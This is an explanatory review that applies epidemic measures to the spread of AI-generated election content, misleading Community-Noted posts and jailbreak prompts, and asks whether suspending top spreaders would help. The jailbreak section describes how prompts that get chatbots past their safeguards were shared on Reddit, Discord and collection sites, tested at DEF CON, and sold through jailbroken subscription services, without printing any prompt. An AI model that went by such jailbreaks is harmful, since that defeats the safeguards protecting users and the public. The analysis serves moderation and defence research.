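In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-generated content in 24.7 million posts about the 2024 US election, made by 3.1 million X users between July and September 2024. They classified 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated using a language model they had trained for the task, and 12% of the images using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

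The study reports that about 3% of "text sharers" accounted for 80% of the AI-generated text, and about 10% of "image sharers" for 80% of the AI-generated images. Based on the study's counts, the 3% cannot be a share of only those people who posted AI-generated text.

The researchers found roughly 339,000 AI-generated texts (1.37% of 24.7 million), posted by 170,980 accounts, or about two per account. Therefore, 3% of these accounts could not have posted 80% of the texts. That would leave only 68,000 texts for the other 166,000 accounts, each of which must have posted at least one to be counted.

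The numbers fit if the 3% is a share of everyone who posted any text, which is all 3.1 million users. Likewise, the 10% must be a share of the 379,025 users who posted any image, not just the 88,045 who posted an AI-generated one.

Since each of the 170,980 accounts posted at least one AI-generated text, at least 103,000 of them are needed to reach 80%, however unequally they posted. That is about 3% of all users, but 60% of those who posted any AI-generated text. So the 3% figure is low mostly because few users posted such text.

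This can be compared with fake news only if both are measured on the same bases. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues counted 2,107 supersharers and 10,464 other people who had posted at least three links to fake news sites. Supersharers were therefore at most 17% of everyone who posted at least one such link.

| Content | Accounts behind 80% | Share of all accounts studied | Share of accounts that posted any |
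|---|---|---|---|
| Links to fake news sites, 2020 | 2,107 | 0.3% | under 17% |
| AI-generated text, 2024 | about 100,000 | about 3% | about 60% |
| AI-generated images, 2024 | about 38,000 | about 1% | about 43% |

The figures in the first percentage column are not perfectly comparable, because the 2020 panel included people who only liked posts, while everyone in the 2024 data had posted about the election. AI-generated content is still less concentrated than fake news whichever base is used, and Chen and colleagues also conclude that it is less skewed.

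Given these counts, if every other account posted only one item, a handful of very prolific accounts could still have posted up to half of the AI-generated text or up to two thirds of the images, but not 80% of either.

Detection errors make the result for text particularly shaky. The detector had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI-generated tweets. But in the election data, human posts vastly outnumber AI-generated ones. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the human posts would produce about 244,000 false alarms, or more than 70% of everything the detector flagged.

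These false alarms would probably fall on many ordinary users, one or two each, and make AI-generated text look more evenly spread than it is. The result for images is more reliable because GPT-4o flagged a much larger share of them. But the researchers tested GPT-4o on human-made pictures from a general collection, and campaign graphics and memes may be harder to classify.

Chen and colleagues also used a measure called the h-index to identify a much smaller group, which they call superspreaders. An account has an h-index of 5 if at least five of its AI-generated posts received at least five retweets each. After excluding accounts with very few posts or no retweets, the researchers took the top 1% by h-index, which gave 175 accounts that posted text and 128 that posted images. This is not the group that posted 80% of the content, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much of the total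 the superspreaders posted.

Among the image superspreaders with a clear political leaning, 64 were on the right and 24 on the left. The text superspreaders were almost evenly split. About 83% of the image superspreaders paid for X Premium, a subscription whose benefits include priority for an account's replies.

The study also found that superspreaders were more likely than other accounts to look automated, but this finding may be unreliable because it relied on Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. When Baribi-Bartov and colleagues manually checked a sample of supersharers with high Botometer scores, only about 7% seemed automated. An account that posts constantly can look like a bot even when a person runs it.

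### Misleading posts made with AI

Content made with AI is often not false. Someone may use a chatbot to tidy a sincere opinion, or an image generator to draw a candidate riding a lion. Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of the posts were misleading, so their results describe the use of AI tools in political discussion, only an unknown part of which is disinformation.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) started instead from posts that users had identified as misleading. On X, volunteers can write a Community Note that corrects or adds context to a post. The note is shown to everyone only if people with differing viewpoints rate it as helpful. The researchers collected 82,076 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025, and used a language model to identify which posts the notes described as AI-generated.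 There were 6,024, or 7.3%.

The misleading AI-generated posts came from smaller and newer accounts than the other misleading posts did, though these accounts still had an average of 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the rest. The collection overrepresents popular posts, because posts from obscure accounts seldom attract enough attention to get a note. The posts in it averaged about two million views each.

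Accounts that shared AI-generated posts were also less likely to be repeat offenders. They averaged 1.44 such posts in the data, compared with 2.43 for accounts that shared other misleading posts. With so few posts each, it takes at least 70% of these accounts to make up 80% of the AI-generated posts. A platform that suspended the accounts with the most notes would therefore miss most of this material.

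Two things could weaken that conclusion. An author with one flagged post may have published dozens of others that nobody flagged. The figures also cover only the people who wrote the posts. A few accounts could have done most of the resharing, as the supersharers did in 2020, but Drolsbach and colleagues couldn't check this because they had only the total number of reposts for each post, not who made them.

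AI-generated posts received 16% more reposts on average than other misleading posts, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as topic, follower count and whether the post included a picture or video. They also received 19% more likes and 12% more views. These are correlations, and people who use AI to make misleading posts may simply be better at choosing what will amuse or annoy an audience.

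Many of the posts may not have persuaded anyone. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to label the posts, and it rated 77% of the AI-generated ones as low in believability, compared with 62% of other misleading posts. Of the AI-generated posts, 19% were about entertainment, nearly twice the share among the other misleading posts. Some people presumably knew a picture was fake and reshared it because it was funny.

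*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) presents CONVEX, a larger collection of this kind. It contains about 150,000 pairs, each consisting of a post with a misleading image or video and a note written up to January 2026. Most of the posts used genuine pictures or footage with a false description. AI-generated media made up 16% of the image cases and 13% of the video cases, although the monthly numbers were rising.

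Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if it was in the top 1% of its month for likes, retweets and replies combined. AI-generated images appeared among viral posts 1.56 times as often as expected from their overall numbers, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as often. Genuine media with false descriptions appeared slightly less often than expected.

They also report that "passive engagement", meaning likes, drove the spread of AI-generated posts. They count retweets and replies as active engagement. Their index compares the two after putting each on a common scale, so a low score means that a post has many likes relative to its retweets and replies. A post with a low score can still have many retweets.

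This is consistent with Drolsbach and colleagues' finding that, before any adjustment, AI-generated posts had 48% more likes than other misleading posts but only 17% more reposts. Liking a post does not make someone a new sharer, so like counts can overstate how contagious a post is. Retweets and replies should also be counted separately, because a retweet creates a new sharer, while a reply may come from someone pointing out that the picture is fake.

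Likes can still help a post spread, because platforms use them in deciding what to show people. A picture might reach a million users through recommendations without many of them resharing it. In that case, no small group of resharers is responsible, and a platform could reduce the spread by changing what it recommends.

### One big broadcast or a long chain

A post can get 1,000 reshares in very different ways. In a broadcast, 1,000 people reshare the original post directly. In a chain, a few people reshare it, a few of their followers do the same, and so on for many generations.

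Removing the original poster early would stop either a broadcast or a chain. Once a broadcast is out, removing the people who reshare it would prevent almost nothing, because they cause hardly any further sharing. A chain can be interrupted later, but each person in it contributes so little that slowing everyone's sharing may work better than removing anyone.

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) measured where cascades fall between these extremes. They traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012, each starting when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition. If a person followed several accounts that had already posted the link, the researchers treated the account that had posted it most recently as that person's source.

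Their measure, structural virality, is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in a cascade:

structural virality = (sum of the distances between every pair) / (number of pairs)

The distance between two accounts is the number of steps between them along the tree of reshares. If 99 people reshare directly from one post, each is one step from the original poster and two steps from the others, so the average distance is just under 2. If the same 100 accounts form a single line, each resharing from the one before, the average is about 34.

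Most cascades were too small for the distinction to matter. The average size was 1.3 accounts, including the original poster. If the average size is 1/(1 − R), this corresponds to an R of about 0.23. Around 99% of posts in the data came from someone who introduced the link or someone who got it directly from that person. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 accounts.

The large cascades varied a lot in shape, but broadcasts dominated. Even for pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, barely above that of a pure broadcast. Larger cascades were generally no more chain-like than smaller ones, although larger news cascades were somewhat more so. The size of the largest single broadcast was the best indicator of how popular something became.

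*Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports a similar pattern for tweets about Ireland's referendum on abortion, with an average structural virality of 1.49. Tiny cascades lower this average, though. The most common score was 1, the score for a post that only one person reshared.

Goel and colleagues also simulated cascades on a network of 25 million accounts to see what could produce these patterns. The simulations did not match the data when all accounts had roughly similar numbers of followers. Giving a few accounts enormous followings reproduced many features of the data, though not the full variety of cascade shapes, even though every follower was equally likely to reshare. Much of the inequality in offspring may therefore come from the inequality in followers, which a platform can see before anything has spread.

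False content may spread differently from the links in this study, most of which led to established news outlets and popular video and picture sites. Petitions had a median structural virality between 7 and 8, which means they spread through longer chains. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because few accounts with huge followings promote petitions. False stories that celebrities and major news organisations avoid could spread through long chains for the same reason, which would fit the long chains of misinformation that González-Bailón and colleagues found on Facebook.

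It is still unclear whether AI-generated misinformation spreads by broadcast, from one account directly to many followers, or by a chain of reshares from person to person. The accounts in the Community Notes studies have large followings, which suggests broadcast. But neither study traced who reshared from whom, and posts from small accounts that spread slowly through reshares would be the least likely to receive a note.

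### Estimates of k online

The dispersion parameter, k, would allow a more direct comparison with disease. In *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, Meagher and Friel (2025) took the model that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used for SARS and fitted it to a random sample of 2,017 discussions from April and May 2019 on r/ireland, a Reddit forum. They treated each post or comment as a case and its direct replies as the new cases it caused.

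For the posts that started discussions, the estimated R was between 0.61 and 0.70 and k was between 0.91 and 1.38. Between 58% and 62% of these posts received no replies. With R and k near the middle of their ranges, about 27% of posts would receive 80% of the direct replies. If replies were spread by chance alone, it would take about 35% of posts to reach that share, so replies are mildly concentrated, but far less than SARS transmission was (k = 0.16).

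Replies were spread more evenly across comments than across posts. R was about the same for comments, but k was between 4.3 and 10, which is close to what chance would produce. Whatever made some posts attract many replies seems to have mattered much less further down the discussion, perhaps because only people who were already interested read that far.

A reply mostly stays within one discussion, while a reshare can put a post in front of a new audience of thousands. The Reddit figures also describe single posts or comments, not accounts, so a low k would not show that the same people were attracting replies every time. The referendum retweets that Gleeson and colleagues studied are a closer match for resharing. They were more concentrated than the Reddit discussions, with about 11% producing 80% of the next round, but that estimate has no k.

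No one appears to have published an estimate of k for AI-generated content. Drolsbach and colleagues used a negative binomial model, but they applied it to each post's total reposts. That total combines people who reshared the original with people who reshared it after seeing someone else's repost. To estimate k, researchers would need to separate these two groups and include AI-generated posts that nobody reshared, which rarely attract a Community Note.

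## How do jailbreak prompts pass from user to user?

Most accounts that posted jailbreak prompts in 2023 posted just one. The few that kept posting for months supplied less than a fifth of the prompts, so this sharing was far less concentrated than the sharing of false news. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or in chat groups, then reached websites where anyone could copy them. Since late 2024, working prompts have become harder to find on public cybercrime forums, and paid services have become part of the supply. But nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count of who shares jailbreak prompts.

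### How concentrated the sharing was

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six groups on the chat platform Discord, three websites where people upload prompts, and a public dataset. To identify jailbreak prompts, the researchers relied mainly on labels users had given their own posts, such as "jailbreak".

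Researchers found 803 accounts that had shared at least one of these prompts. Of these, 632 (79%) shared only once. Another 28 (3.5%) stayed active for more than 100 days and shared about nine prompts each, for a total of roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts in three groups over 250 days.

If each one-time sharer posted a single prompt, it would take 67% of the accounts to reach 80% of the prompts. Excluding the 81 prompts from sources that do not list accounts leaves 1,324. The 171 accounts that shared more than once would have posted 692 of these, or about four each, so reaching 80% would take all 171 plus 367 one-time sharers. In 2020, under 17% of the accounts that posted links to fake news sites posted 80% of those links.

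As with AI-generated text, though, the 67% is a poor measure of how unequal the sharing was, because the accounts averaged only 1.65 prompts each. The share posted by the most prolific accounts is a better measure. The top 28 must have posted at least 19% of the 1,324 prompts, because the 28 long-lasting accounts posted that share. They can't have posted more than 31%, because each of the other 143 repeat sharers posted at least two prompts. If the prompts had been distributed among the accounts by chance alone, the top 28 would have posted about 9%. So there were some heavy sharers, but they accounted for a much smaller share of the total than the heaviest sharers of fake news did.

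Stopping all 171 repeat sharers before they posted anything would have left 713 prompts, about half of the collection. One-time sharers posted 632 of these, and the other 81 have no listed account. Halving the number of prompts probably achieves less than halving the number of false news links, because a user needs only one prompt that works and can often use another if one is missing.

The overall figures hide large differences between places:

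| Source | Accounts sharing jailbreak prompts | Prompts | Prompts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak (Reddit) | 183 | 225 | 1.2 |
| r/ChatGPT (Reddit) | 147 | 176 | 1.2 |
| FlowGPT (website) | 254 | 405 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT (Discord) | 106 | 214 | 2.0 |
| Spreadsheet Warriors (Discord) | 3 | 61 | 20.3 |
| JailbreakChat (website) | not listed | 79 | unknown |

Removing three accounts would have stopped all the jailbreak sharing that Shen and colleagues found in Spreadsheet Warriors. But that group supplied only 4% of their collection, and hardly any user on the Reddit forums stood out as a major sharer.

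Some people may also have run several accounts. If so, a few people could look like many occasional sharers, and the sharing would be more concentrated than it seems.

### Uploads are not uses

The figures so far measure volume, so a prompt that nobody tried counts as much as one that thousands of people copied. Shen and colleagues could not see who took a prompt from whom, and nobody appears to have measured how many new sharers each sharer produces, so there is no estimate of R or k for jailbreak prompts.

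Many of the uploads may not have been much use to other people either. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked 2,674 distinct prompts, all marked as jailbreaks, from a larger version of the same collection. Only about a third were reusable, meaning that a user could combine them with any request. At least 1,036 of the others, all from FlowGPT, were written for a single purpose, often to obtain one particular piece of sexual fiction. Shen and colleagues found that three people labeling a sample of prompts nearly always agreed on which were jailbreaks, but that agreement doesn't show that the prompts were reusable.

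Evidence about actual use is scarce. Piet and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks in WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot. They found 54 reusable ones among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.3%. They read only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a test model, so they would have missed jailbreaks that failed on it.

Use of jailbreak prompts could be concentrated even though sharing is not. JailbreakChat ranked prompts by votes, which presumably led many visitors to the same few. To build test data, Piet and colleagues assumed that novices choose prompts in proportion to their vote counts, while experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. In the resulting data, different prompts dominated at different times of the year. The model is plausible, but it is based on assumptions about users' choices rather than observations of them.

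### Most prompts disappear quickly

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families to see how the prompts developed over time. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger families came from about 24 accounts, appeared in seven sources and lasted 208 days.

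Jailbreak prompts seem to spread rather like SARS, where most introductions died out and a few grew into large outbreaks, but the reason may be different. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on a prompt, and write new versions of it, when it works. In that case, much of the variation in spread comes from the prompt rather than the person who posts it. Suspending the account that posted a very effective prompt would do little once other people had copied it, because their copies would work just as well.

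The families also don't show who influenced whom. If two people have similar prompts, one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third person on a site the researchers didn't monitor.

### From chat groups to collection websites

Most of the large families of jailbreak prompts began on Reddit or Discord. The earliest appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and by 9 February variants were appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Families tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

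Prompt families that began on Discord generally took longer to spread. One took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Such a family is easiest to contain while it is still inside one group, but an AI company is least likely to know about it then.

During 2023, websites replaced Reddit and Discord as the main source of jailbreak prompts. Until August, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the prompts each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Some of this increase may consist of the single-purpose prompts that Piet and colleagues later excluded, since those came from the website FlowGPT.

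A collection website spreads jailbreak prompts more like a contaminated well spreads disease than like an infectious person does. Visitors can take a prompt without any contact with the person who uploaded it. The prompt stays on the site after that person has gone, so catching the uploader does not stop others from taking it.

JailbreakChat shows how little such a site depends on any one contributor. Fortune (2023) reported that one person built it early that year from prompts seen on Reddit and other forums and some of his own. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Suspending the original authors from Reddit would not have removed their prompts from the site. Shen and colleagues found nothing new there after May 2023, but archived copies from that December still display prompts and vote counts.

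The large forums worked in much the same way. Only 183 accounts shared jailbreak prompts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak during the study, although the forum had about 13,500 members. If most of the others only read the prompts, they added nothing to R but could still use them. A measure that lowered R might therefore leave most of the harm in place as long as people could read the existing prompts.

Closing a site cuts off all its visitors at once, no matter who supplied the prompts. But prompts are easy to copy. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 reusable prompts from archived snapshots of JailbreakChat after its owner had stopped maintaining it. Closing a site is likely to help most if its users have no similar site to move to, or if the prompts stop working before someone can post them elsewhere.

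### People who write their own

People can also write jailbreak prompts without copying them from other users. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to write jailbreak prompts and found that they often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models. The participants had all used ChatGPT before, but the researchers deliberately recruited a more varied group than the enthusiasts who write prompts online. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help them write.

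A public contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, provided similar evidence in August 2023. According to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), about 2,200 people tested eight AI models. In 2,702 conversations, or 15.5% of the total, they got a model to break its rules or reveal sensitive information. That averages more than one success per participant, although the most skilled may have had many and others none.

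Ordinary users also try to jailbreak chatbots. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of the 834 who answered the question, 28% had tried to get output that a chatbot had refused to give, and about half of those had tried several times. They were about equally likely to mention entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information. Since 36% of adults in the wider sample used chatbots weekly, that is roughly one adult in ten.

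The survey counts attempts at jailbreaking, whether or not they succeeded, and defines the term broadly. One respondent, for example, had simply felt that the chatbot misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert also did not establish whether people wrote their own prompts or found them online. Still, the number of people willing to try appears to be far larger than the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found posting prompts.

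Anyone who devises a jailbreak prompt and posts it introduces a new prompt into circulation. If willingness to post, rather than the ability to write a working prompt, limits the number of these introductions, many people would be able to replace the current sharers if they were suspended.

The dates of the large families also suggest that new ones were introduced often. Eight of the 11 largest first appeared in the nine weeks between 8 January and 11 March 2023. Some probably borrowed from each other, so the eight were not entirely separate inventions. But an AI company that suppressed one of them in March would still have faced the other seven.

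All this evidence is from 2024 or earlier, when safeguards were weaker. Inventing a working prompt is probably harder now, which would make new ones rarer and each one more valuable to share.

### What has changed since 2024

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which examined discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026. After late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. In 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, but the methods had become more elaborate.

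How a prompt spreads matters more if it works for only a week. In 2023, prompts took an average of 23 days to reach a collection website, and at that pace, the prompt would stop working before it got there. People in the group where it first appeared could use it, but most visitors to public sites would find only expired prompts. The delay may have shortened since then, but no one has measured it again.

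Many forum users responded by sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. A downloaded copy changes only if its owner changes it, so a jailbreak that works on it today will still work next year, and an old collection of these jailbreaks remains as good as a new one. Hughes and colleagues note that open-weight models were generally slower and much less useful than the main chatbots.

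Hughes and colleagues read thousands of threads but did not measure how long individual jailbreaks lasted. They also studied only forums that anyone could join. More capable criminals may exchange working prompts in private, and anyone with a working prompt has good reason not to advertise it.

The best-known hobbyist forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site. That is about 17 times as many as Shen and colleagues reported. Many users moved to Discord. X also announced terms that would prohibit jailbreaking from January 2026.

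There are no figures on whether people shared fewer prompts after the ban. Moving to Discord might slow the spread, since prompts that began there in 2023 took longer to reach other platforms. The move could also keep prompts working longer by making them harder for AI companies to find.

Who shares also depends on the platform. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) compares communities on 4chan and Reddit that exchange ways of making fake sexual images of real people without their consent. On 4chan, most of the sharing came from people who made the images and people who taught others to make them. They discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and model variants that anyone could download. On Reddit, most of the sharing came from people promoting commercial tools. The 4chan group used one discussion thread at a time and started another whenever it reached the site's post limit, so the discussion continued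 after each thread filled up.

Unlike users of these forums, subscribers to paid services typically receive answers from a chatbot that the operator has already jailbroken, and may never see the prompt. Those who don't see it can't pass it on, and all subscribers depend on the operator. According to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, the market had consolidated around lasting providers of this kind by the end of 2025. Rapid7, another security company, reports that in early 2026 many services offered subscriptions, private support and delivery through the messaging app Telegram. Most appeared to repackage existing models.

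Some of these services operate openly. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a chatbot for cybercriminals that appears in Google's search results and has a public price list. Researchers traced its main abilities to rented access to Grok, xAI's model. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports on another subscription service, which can produce malware.

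Acting on a few operators looks more promising here than it does for prompts on Reddit, but the known market is small. Group-IB, also a security company, puts subscriptions at $30 to $200 a month and counts just over 1,000 users. Private services may have many more. But security companies sell protection against these services, so they have some incentive to make the services sound important. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of the services had declined since early 2024. They also found many requests for free access and little evidence that the services helped anyone commit crimes.

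Customers may also have free alternatives. In 2024, after one widely reported service closed, people who said they were its developers argued that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. Forum users later began complaining that such jailbreaks stopped working within a week.

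## Can the main spreaders be picked out in advance, and how much would removing them cut?

Two months of Twitter data from early 2020 were enough to identify ten accounts whose posts received over a third of all retweets of links to low-credibility sites during the next eight months. The effect of removing those accounts is less certain, because the estimate assumes nobody would have taken their place. Misleading AI-generated posts and jailbreak prompts look much harder to stop this way, since most of the accounts known to have posted them appear in the data only once.

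### The part played by luck

Suppose 1,000 accounts are equally good at attracting reshares. Each gets one a month on average, and the monthly numbers follow a Poisson distribution. In January, about 80 accounts will get three or more. Those 8% of accounts receive about 26% of January's reshares, so deleting them from the January data appears to cut sharing by 26%. But their high counts were due to luck, so suspending them on 1 February would cut that month's reshares by only about 8%, the same as suspending any other 80 accounts.

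Real accounts do differ, so some of a high rank is earned. The gamma-Poisson model that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used for disease gives a rough idea of how much. If an account received x reshares this month, the model predicts that next month it will receive, on average,

m + (x − m) × m/(m + k)

where m is the average for all accounts and k is the dispersion parameter for lasting differences between them. The fraction m/(m + k) is the part of an account's lead that persists. Take an account with 10 reshares when the average is 1. If k is 0.16, as for SARS in Singapore, the account should get about 8.8 reshares next month. If k is 5, it should get only 2.5.

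Even this overstates how well the ranking works, because it assumes that each account's expected number of reshares stays the same. In practice, people lose interest in a topic or stop posting, so a fair test ranks accounts using one period and counts what they spread in a later one.

### Ways of ranking accounts

A platform can rank accounts by how much they post, how many followers they have or how many reshares their posts receive. It can also use the h-index, which began as a measure of scholars' influence. An account's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its posts each received at least h reshares. Three invented accounts show how the rankings can disagree:

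| Account | Reshares received by each post | Posts | Total reshares | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 906 | 2 |
| B | 40, 30, 20, 12, 9 | 5 | 111 | 5 |
| C | 1 on each of 40 posts | 40 | 40 | 1 |

C ranks first by volume, A by total reshares and B by h-index. A's total depends on one popular post, and that success may never happen again. The h-index is meant to find accounts like B, which has attracted reshares with every post.

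### Tests that rank first and count later

In a 10% sample of tweets, DeVerna and colleagues found 47,012 accounts that had posted a link to a low-credibility site in January or February 2020, and ranked them. They then removed the accounts in ranked order from the March to October retweet data and counted how many retweets disappeared with them.

Deleting the top ten accounts by h-index removed 34.6% of the retweets, and deleting the top ten by total reshares removed 34.3%. The best possible ten, chosen with full knowledge of the later eight months, would have removed 38.1%. Deleting 1,000 accounts removed 73% to 78%, compared with a best possible 81%. So luck seems to have played only a small part at the top of these rankings.

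Follower count was a poor way to pick out the main spreaders. DeVerna and colleagues found that deleting the ten most-followed accounts removed almost none of the retweets, probably because accounts that large seldom post such links. Ranking accounts by how automated they looked worked even less well, and most of the retweets remained after more than 2,000 deletions.

About 13% of the later retweets went to accounts that had not posted a low-credibility link in January or February, so a ranking based on links from those months could not have caught everyone.

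Baribi-Bartov and colleagues ran a similar test on their panel of American voters, ranking people by how many fake news links they posted. They identified the 1,639 people who posted 80% of the panel's fake news links in August 2020, then imagined that Twitter had suspended them all. The same people posted 67% of the fake news links from September to November. In this case, a ranking made after the event would have exaggerated the benefit of suspending people, putting it at 80% instead of 67%.

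Of the 1,639 people, 1,421 were also among the 2,107 supersharers identified from the whole period. The other 218 (13%) would have lost their accounts because of their activity in August alone. The first round would have missed the remaining 686 supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues point out that Twitter could have caught more of them by repeating the process each month.

These two tests involve different kinds of accounts. DeVerna and colleagues looked for accounts whose original posts other people retweeted, while the supersharers mostly retweeted other people's posts. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, compared both kinds, along with accounts that seemed to coordinate their resharing. Using two collections of tweets about COVID-19, one in Italian and one multilingual, they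 ranked accounts on the first 80% of reshares and tested the rankings on the last 20%.

They also tried two refinements. One was a version of the h-index that gives more weight to recent activity. It calculates a separate h-index for each 14-day period and then averages the new value with the previous score. An account whose h-index goes 8, 4, 0 ends with a score of 3, while one that goes 0, 4, 8 ends with 5. The other refinement was a machine-learning model that combined measures of all three kinds of behaviour. The table shows the share of low-credibility reshares that disappeared with the top ten accounts:

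| Ranking | Italian tweets | Multilingual tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Total reshares received | 40.4% | 49.0% |
| h-index | 40.4% | 51.3% |
| h-index weighted towards recent activity | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Machine-learning model | 45.8% | 46.8% |

Verdolotti and colleagues recommend taking time into account when picking out the main spreaders. Doing so helped by about five percentage points on the Italian data, but using the plain h-index removed more on the multilingual data. A platform would probably lose little by using the simplest method.

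The percentages are higher than in the study by DeVerna and colleagues partly because Verdolotti and colleagues counted reshares that an account made as well as those it received. They also based their ranking on most of a year's data, and only 3% to 5% of the later reshares involved accounts that were not in that data.

For the top ten accounts, the machine-learning model relied mainly on how many reshares their posts received. For accounts ranked between 100 and 1,000, the number of low-credibility posts they had reshared themselves mattered most. These lower-ranked accounts each contribute little, and Verdolotti and colleagues suggest that limits on sharing or changes to recommendations may suit them better than action against individual accounts.

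### Rankings tested on the data that produced them

Two studies published in 2026 ranked accounts and counted their effect in the same data, so their results are not forecasts.

*Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of ranking 7,043 accounts whose tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories other users had retweeted. Some rankings used likes and replies, and some gave extra weight to retweets by accounts with many followers. The h-index did best when only a few accounts could be removed. Removing its top seven accounts cut conspiracy retweets by 12.4%, close to the best possible 13.4%. Rankings based on the average response to each tweet did worst.

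That near-perfect score shows that the h-index is a good shortcut for finding the accounts with the most retweets in the data, but not that the same seven would have stayed on top. Kramer and colleagues also note that many conspiracy accounts and tweets had disappeared before the data was collected, so some of the biggest spreaders may be missing.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023. They found 11 groups, with 541 accounts in total, whose members kept retweeting the same accounts or posting the same words. Of the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted, they judged 12 misleading, and 178 accounts had retweeted at least one of those 12.

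Removing the nine accounts that had retweeted the most misleading posts, or 5% of the 178, cut misleading retweets by 18.6%. Removing 30 cut them by 37.1%. Misleading retweets were much less concentrated here than in the other studies. Even those nine accounts had retweeted only four or five of the misleading posts each, and 147 of the 178 had retweeted just one.

These cuts also depended on knowing which 12 posts were misleading. When Elmas and colleagues instead ranked accounts by how often they had retweeted any of the 191 posts, removing the top 30 cut far fewer retweets of misleading posts, and the groups still amplified all 12 to some extent. The heaviest retweeters mostly promoted advocacy.

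Many of the coordinated groups may have been doing nothing wrong. One was copying a Quaker organisation's appeal for a ceasefire, and another was asking for satellite internet in Gaza. Toxic language did not identify the groups spreading misleading posts either. The group with the most toxic language had retweeted none of the 12 misleading posts, while one of the least toxic had retweeted five.

Elmas and colleagues used a language model to find posts that might be misleading, and one researcher then checked the 12 it flagged. Any misleading posts the model missed would not appear in the results. With so few posts, the percentages are best used to compare the two methods.

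### What deleting accounts from old data leaves out

All these figures come from dismantling analyses, which assume that no new account replaces a deleted one, other accounts don't post more in response, and followers don't find the same content elsewhere.

If half of the lost sharing came back by one of these routes, the 34.6% cut from removing ten accounts would shrink to about 17%. Nobody can determine the true fraction from the old data. Substitution seems fairly easy for links, because the website stays online and anyone can post the link again. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues warn that suspended people might post from other accounts.

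Counting retweets can also underestimate how much suspending a superspreader would reduce the spread of links. Someone who sees a link in a superspreader's tweet may post it in a new tweet of their own. The superspreader's retweet count leaves out that tweet, though the suspension might have prevented it.

In epidemic terms, removing a post's author prevents an introduction and the whole cascade that would have followed. This can cut a lot of sharing at once, provided that other people don't start similar cascades, but it doesn't lower the reproduction number, R, in the cascades that others do start. Suspending people who mainly reshare does lower R, but only to the extent that their followers would have reshared the content in turn.

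A large cut in sharing can also mean a much smaller cut in what people see. Supersharers supplied only 24% of the fake news available to their average follower. If removing the August list had cut supply in proportion to its share of links, that follower would have lost only about a fifth of this fake news, even if nothing had replaced it.

### Accounts with no record to rank

None of these tests specifically covered AI-generated content, and nobody appears to have run one for jailbreak prompts. Some earlier figures still limit how well spreaders could be picked out in advance, because a ranking based on past behaviour cannot catch an account before its first offence.

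In the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, accounts that posted misleading AI-generated content on X averaged 1.44 such posts each. Since 100 of every 144 posts were an account's first, suspending every account immediately after its first such post would have prevented at most 31% of these posts. Other misleading posts averaged 2.43 per account, so the limit for them is 59%. The real limits may be higher, since many misleading posts never receive a Community Note. But X could not have acted immediately, because volunteers need time to write and rate a note.

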